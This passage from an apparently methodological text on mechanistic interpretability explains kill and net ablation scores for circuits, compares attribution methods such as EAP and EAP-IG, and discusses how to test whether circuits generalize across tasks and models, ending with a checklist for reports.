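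kill = (Y intact − Y without the circuit) / (Y intact − Y without any candidate component)

In the main experiments, the candidate components are all the attention heads in the model. If the logit difference is 4 in the intact model, 1 without the circuit and 0 without any heads, kill is (4 − 1)/(4 − 0) = 0.75.

The net score subtracts the damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average of max(0, kill) over the other tasks

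Suppose the same heads have kill scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and −0.3 on four other tasks. The negative score means the task improved, and it counts as zero so that it can't offset damage to the other tasks. The average is 0.3, so net is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested circuits of up to about 25 heads on five tasks in three language models. They summarized each curve with the circuit recognition score, which gives more weight to small circuits. In the table, EAP and EAP-IG rank heads by signed effect, with the most helpful first. The figures cover all 15 combinations of model and task.

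| Method | Average kill | Average net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact effect of each head, signed | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The contrast was sharpest for EAP-IG in Qwen3-1.7B. It matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative for three. Its circuits for different tasks shared many heads, with an average Jaccard index of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for circuits based on each head's exact effect. Ablating those heads disrupted the target task but disrupted the other tasks even more on average.

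Reusing a circuit across tasks lowers its net scores. Suppose a method returns the same circuit for all five tasks. Each task's net score is its own kill score minus the average of the other four, so the five net scores add up to zero. Unless the circuit damages every task equally, at least one net score is negative, however high the kill scores are.

A low net score therefore counts against the claim that a circuit is specific to one task, but not against the claim that it is general, because removing a mechanism that all five tasks need would also damage performance on all five. Li and Subramani began by treating low specificity as a flaw, but in discussing their own results they add that training may produce reusable mechanisms, which could help a model handle new situations.

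When testing a claim that a mechanism is general within limits, the controls should be behaviors that the claim excludes. Suppose ablating A gives a kill score of 0.8 on each of the four behaviors it is claimed to cover and 0.1 on each of the other six. The ordinary net score for one covered behavior subtracts the average over the other nine, which is (3 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.1)/9 = 0.33, and leaves 0.47. This penalizes A for covering the other three behaviors in the claim. Subtracting only the average over the six excluded behaviors avoids that penalty and gives 0.7. W would get a kill score of 1 on all ten behaviors, and there would be no behaviors outside its claim to use as controls.

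If ablating a mechanism damages many behaviors, that is only weak evidence that the mechanism is general. Ablating an MLP block that every task depends on for basic processing would also damage them all. Ablating a large random set of components might do the same, so Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. A convincing case for generality would show both that ablating the mechanism damages the claimed behaviors and that the mechanism transfers successfully between them.

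A small drop in score is also inconclusive, because other components may compensate. In GPT-2 small, replacing the activations of the main Name Mover Heads lowered the score by only 0.14, while replacing those of their backups lowered it by 0.74. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the test while holding some later components at their normal values so they couldn't compensate. The effect was then 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

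### Generality across models

A claim may also extend beyond the network in which the circuit was found. We can't test such a claim directly by looking for shared edges, because the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. There is no particular reason to expect the third head in one model to do the same job as the third head in another, even if both models have the same design and training data.

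Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which mechanisms in different models can correspond:

- Functional: components in each model do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they occupy similar layers, either by number or by relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way.
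- Configurational: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token. The models were four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. Trott tracked the strongest such head in each model through training. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the models. The heads typically appeared after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their positions varied considerably more, especially between models of different sizes.

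For these heads, a claim about when the mechanism develops would therefore generalize better than a claim about where it is. The evidence is limited because all the models belong to one family and had the same training data. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, and notes that this is not enough to establish what they do. Induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences, satisfy more of the criteria. Other researchers have found them in models of different sizes, at similar relative depths and stages of training, and always working with a head that attends to the previous token.

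Hu and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to find the level at which an explanation is stable. If the heads differ between models but the sequence of operations doesn't, the general claim should be about the operations.

To judge whether a mechanism is general, researchers need a way to write down the operations so that they can compare them. *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) proposes expressing circuits as logical theories. Each circuit gets two descriptions. One records what its components do, using evidence about their causal effects and the roles of the tokens they handle. The other is a set of rules about the circuit's structure, which a program learns from properties that don't depend on the model's size.

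Researchers can then compare circuits by θ-subsumption, a standard test of whether one logical rule is at least as general as another. One rule subsumes another if filling in its variables turns its conditions into a subset of the other's. For example, suppose a general rule has the conditions "X detects a repeated word" and "Y reads from X", and a specific circuit has the conditions "head 5 detects a repeated word", "head 8 reads from head 5" and "head 9 copies a name". If we set X to head 5 and Y to head 8, the rule's conditions match the circuit's first two, so the rule subsumes the circuit.

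Aljaafari and colleagues report that their structural rules separated different kinds of circuits substantially better than standard measures of graph similarity did, and that the rules could transfer between models of different sizes and families. Their functional descriptions also distinguished between tasks that rely on attention heads to copy and tasks that rely on MLPs to bind items together.

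Finding that circuits in two models follow the same rule is informative only if the rule substantially constrains which circuits qualify. A rule with no conditions fits every circuit, just as the argument pattern "α, therefore α" spuriously unifies all accepted statements by deriving each from itself. A claim that two models share a mechanism should therefore state the rule and give examples of circuits that don't satisfy it.

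### What to state in a report

Few studies can run all of these tests. A report of a general mechanism should still state the following, and say which parts nobody has tested:

- the list of behaviors, when the researchers fixed it, and the faithfulness that counts as coverage
- agreement with the network on its correct answers and on its errors, as separate figures
- the size of each separately found circuit, the size of their union, and the overlap between repeated searches on one behavior
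- transfer in both directions, including any overshoot and the smallest difference the test could detect
- the damage from ablating the circuit, both on the claimed behaviors and on control tasks outside the claim
- the models tested, and whether the mechanism corresponds across them in function, development, position or structure
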